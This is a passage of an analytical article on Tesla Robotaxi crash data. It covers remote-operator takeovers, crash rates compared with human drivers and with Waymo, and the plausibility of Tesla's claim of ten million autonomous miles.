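Motorhead reports that a remote operator was driving the car in five of the 43 Robotaxi crashes. Three of the five happened after Tesla began offering unsupervised rides in January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue on its own before the operator took over. The report on the fifth crash gives no reason for the takeover.

Tesla marked its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five reports. In two of them, it didn't list a remote operator as the driver, and only the written description shows that one was in control. Anyone counting crashes from the standard fields alone would therefore blame the software for a person's mistake and underestimate how often people drive these cars.

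Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. That would be true however safe takeovers are, because companies file these reports only after a crash. Tesla's operators may have completed thousands of other takeovers safely, but the company hasn't published the number, so outsiders can't calculate how risky a takeover is.

Basenor argues that a car that stops and hands over to a remote operator is working as designed, and that the operator then has to drive it properly. This is a fair defense of the software's decision to stop, but a less convincing defense of the service, because passengers and other road users bear the risk whether the software or the operator makes the mistake. The danger should be limited, since Tesla says its operators can drive a car at no more than 10 mph.

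Waymo and Zoox appear to have had no crashes of this kind. They have filed more than 2,700 reports since 2021, and Motorhead found none that described a remote operator driving at the time. This fits Waymo's statement to Senator Markey that it had never used remote driving.

### Do the cars crash more often than people?

Critics have usually compared Tesla's reported crashes with those of human drivers. In February, EVXL calculated that the Austin cars crashed once every 57,000 miles, while human drivers had one police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles. On these numbers, Tesla's cars crashed almost nine times as often, even though most of them had monitors aboard.

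The two figures count different things, because police never hear about many of the small collisions that Tesla has to report to NHTSA. Tesla's methodology for supervised FSD cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported. If that share held for all crashes, human drivers would crash about once every 200,000 miles, and the gap would shrink to a factor of 3.5. It would shrink further if human drivers also had to report every contact at walking speed.

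Tesla's driverless fleet had more crashes in August and September because it drove much more, but its crash rate fell by more than half, according to Tesla's mileage figures. The fleet had nine crashes in roughly 380,000 miles up to the end of July, or one every 42,000 miles. It had 15 in about 1.6 million miles over the next two months, or one every 107,000. For this fleet, the figures don't fit Motorhead's newer argument that the cars are getting worse, with crashes rising faster than miles. The September count could still grow if Tesla files late reports.

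Tesla has played down the crashes. In July, Ashok Elluswamy said that the fleet had driven its 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident and that the reported ones involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary", according to Fox Business. He didn't define "notable". His description may have fit the few driverless crashes up to then, but it doesn't fit later incidents in which a Cybercab hit a pothole or drove across a sidewalk, because the car was moving and nobody had run into it.

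The evidence is consistent with Tesla's cars having more minor collisions than human drivers but injuring fewer people. A car that often bumps into poles at low speed will do badly in EVXL's comparison and well in Tesla's. Most passengers would probably care more about Tesla's measure.

Tesla's crash figures for supervised FSD can't establish how safe the driverless Cybercab service is, because they come from cars with a supervising driver. Fortune reported that Tesla claimed one crash for every 6.36 million miles in those cars in the third quarter of 2025.

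### How Tesla compares with Waymo

Waymo has far more evidence for its safety claims. It had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Lambert, and was averaging 3.9 million a week. At that pace, it drives the total mileage in Tesla's October report in less than six days.

By March, Waymo's data hub showed 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. That meant 544 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 120 and human drivers would have had about 660. Serious-injury crashes were 92% lower and airbag deployments 83% lower. By September, the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

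Waymo also publishes results for individual cities where it has driven enough for a statistical comparison. In June, it added Atlanta, where its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 5.4 million miles. That is almost nine times the distance Tesla had driven without monitors in Dallas by October. Even over that distance, human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, so the Atlanta figures are also weak evidence about such crashes.

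Like Tesla's, these are a company's claims about its own cars. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative wrote that "we don’t yet know" whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver, according to Fortune (2026). The human benchmark also varies by city. In one version of Waymo's data, it was 3.77 injury crashes per million miles across all the company's cities but less than two in Phoenix. Tesla's implied benchmark of 2.9 is within that range, so it doesn't look inflated.

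Tesla's record is too short to show whether its cars are safer than Waymo's. Live in the Future gives Waymo's rate as 0.41 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet with that rate would average about 1.3 injury crashes in 3.1 million miles and would have none 28% of the time. Tesla has had zero, or one if Motorhead is right, so its cars could be as safe as Waymo's, safer, or two or three times as likely to injure someone.

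Crash report rates don't differ much between the companies either. The 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox come to very roughly one for every 100,000 of Waymo's driverless miles, while Tesla's driverless cars had one about every 83,000 miles up to September. The comparison is crude, because it counts Zoox's crashes without its miles and leaves out miles with test drivers. Still, Waymo's injury record shows that a company can file many reports and have few serious crashes.

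Musk has treated mileage as a sign that Tesla is winning. In late October he wrote that the race with Waymo in Austin "was never a real contest", after Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles there in one week and a chart showed Waymo at 406,000. Lambert pointed out that the Waymo figure was a weekly average from April to June. Nationwide, Waymo was driving about seven times as much as Tesla. Mileage measures the size of a service and supports a claim about safety only when combined with the number of crashes.

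### The claim of ten million miles

On December 2, Tesla claimed more than ten million autonomous miles but did not give a crash count. Kothari noted that the total may include supervised or test miles.

The fleet's total could have risen from 3.1 million to about 10 million miles in six and a half weeks without including supervised miles, though the jump looks suspicious. According to 常岩CY (2026), in *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里*, Tesla's mileage counter showed the fleet driving about 230,000 miles a day, up from about 81,000 a month and a half earlier. The earlier rate matches the 558,000 driverless miles driven in the week ending October 18. If the daily distance grew steadily between those two rates, the fleet added about seven million miles, for a total of 10.1 million.

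The new rate is also physically plausible. Across the roughly 1,300 vehicles that Robotaxi Tracker counted in early December, it comes to about 177 miles per vehicle a day, which a taxi running around the clock can cover. So Tesla probably used the same definition as in its safety report, though it could have since started to include other miles.

If all ten million miles were driverless, Tesla's benchmark implies that human drivers would have had about 29 injury crashes over the same distance. About 20 of those would have happened since October 18, the period in which Tesla was expanding fastest and added the Cybercab in Dallas. A count of injuries for those weeks would be a much better test of the service than the October report.
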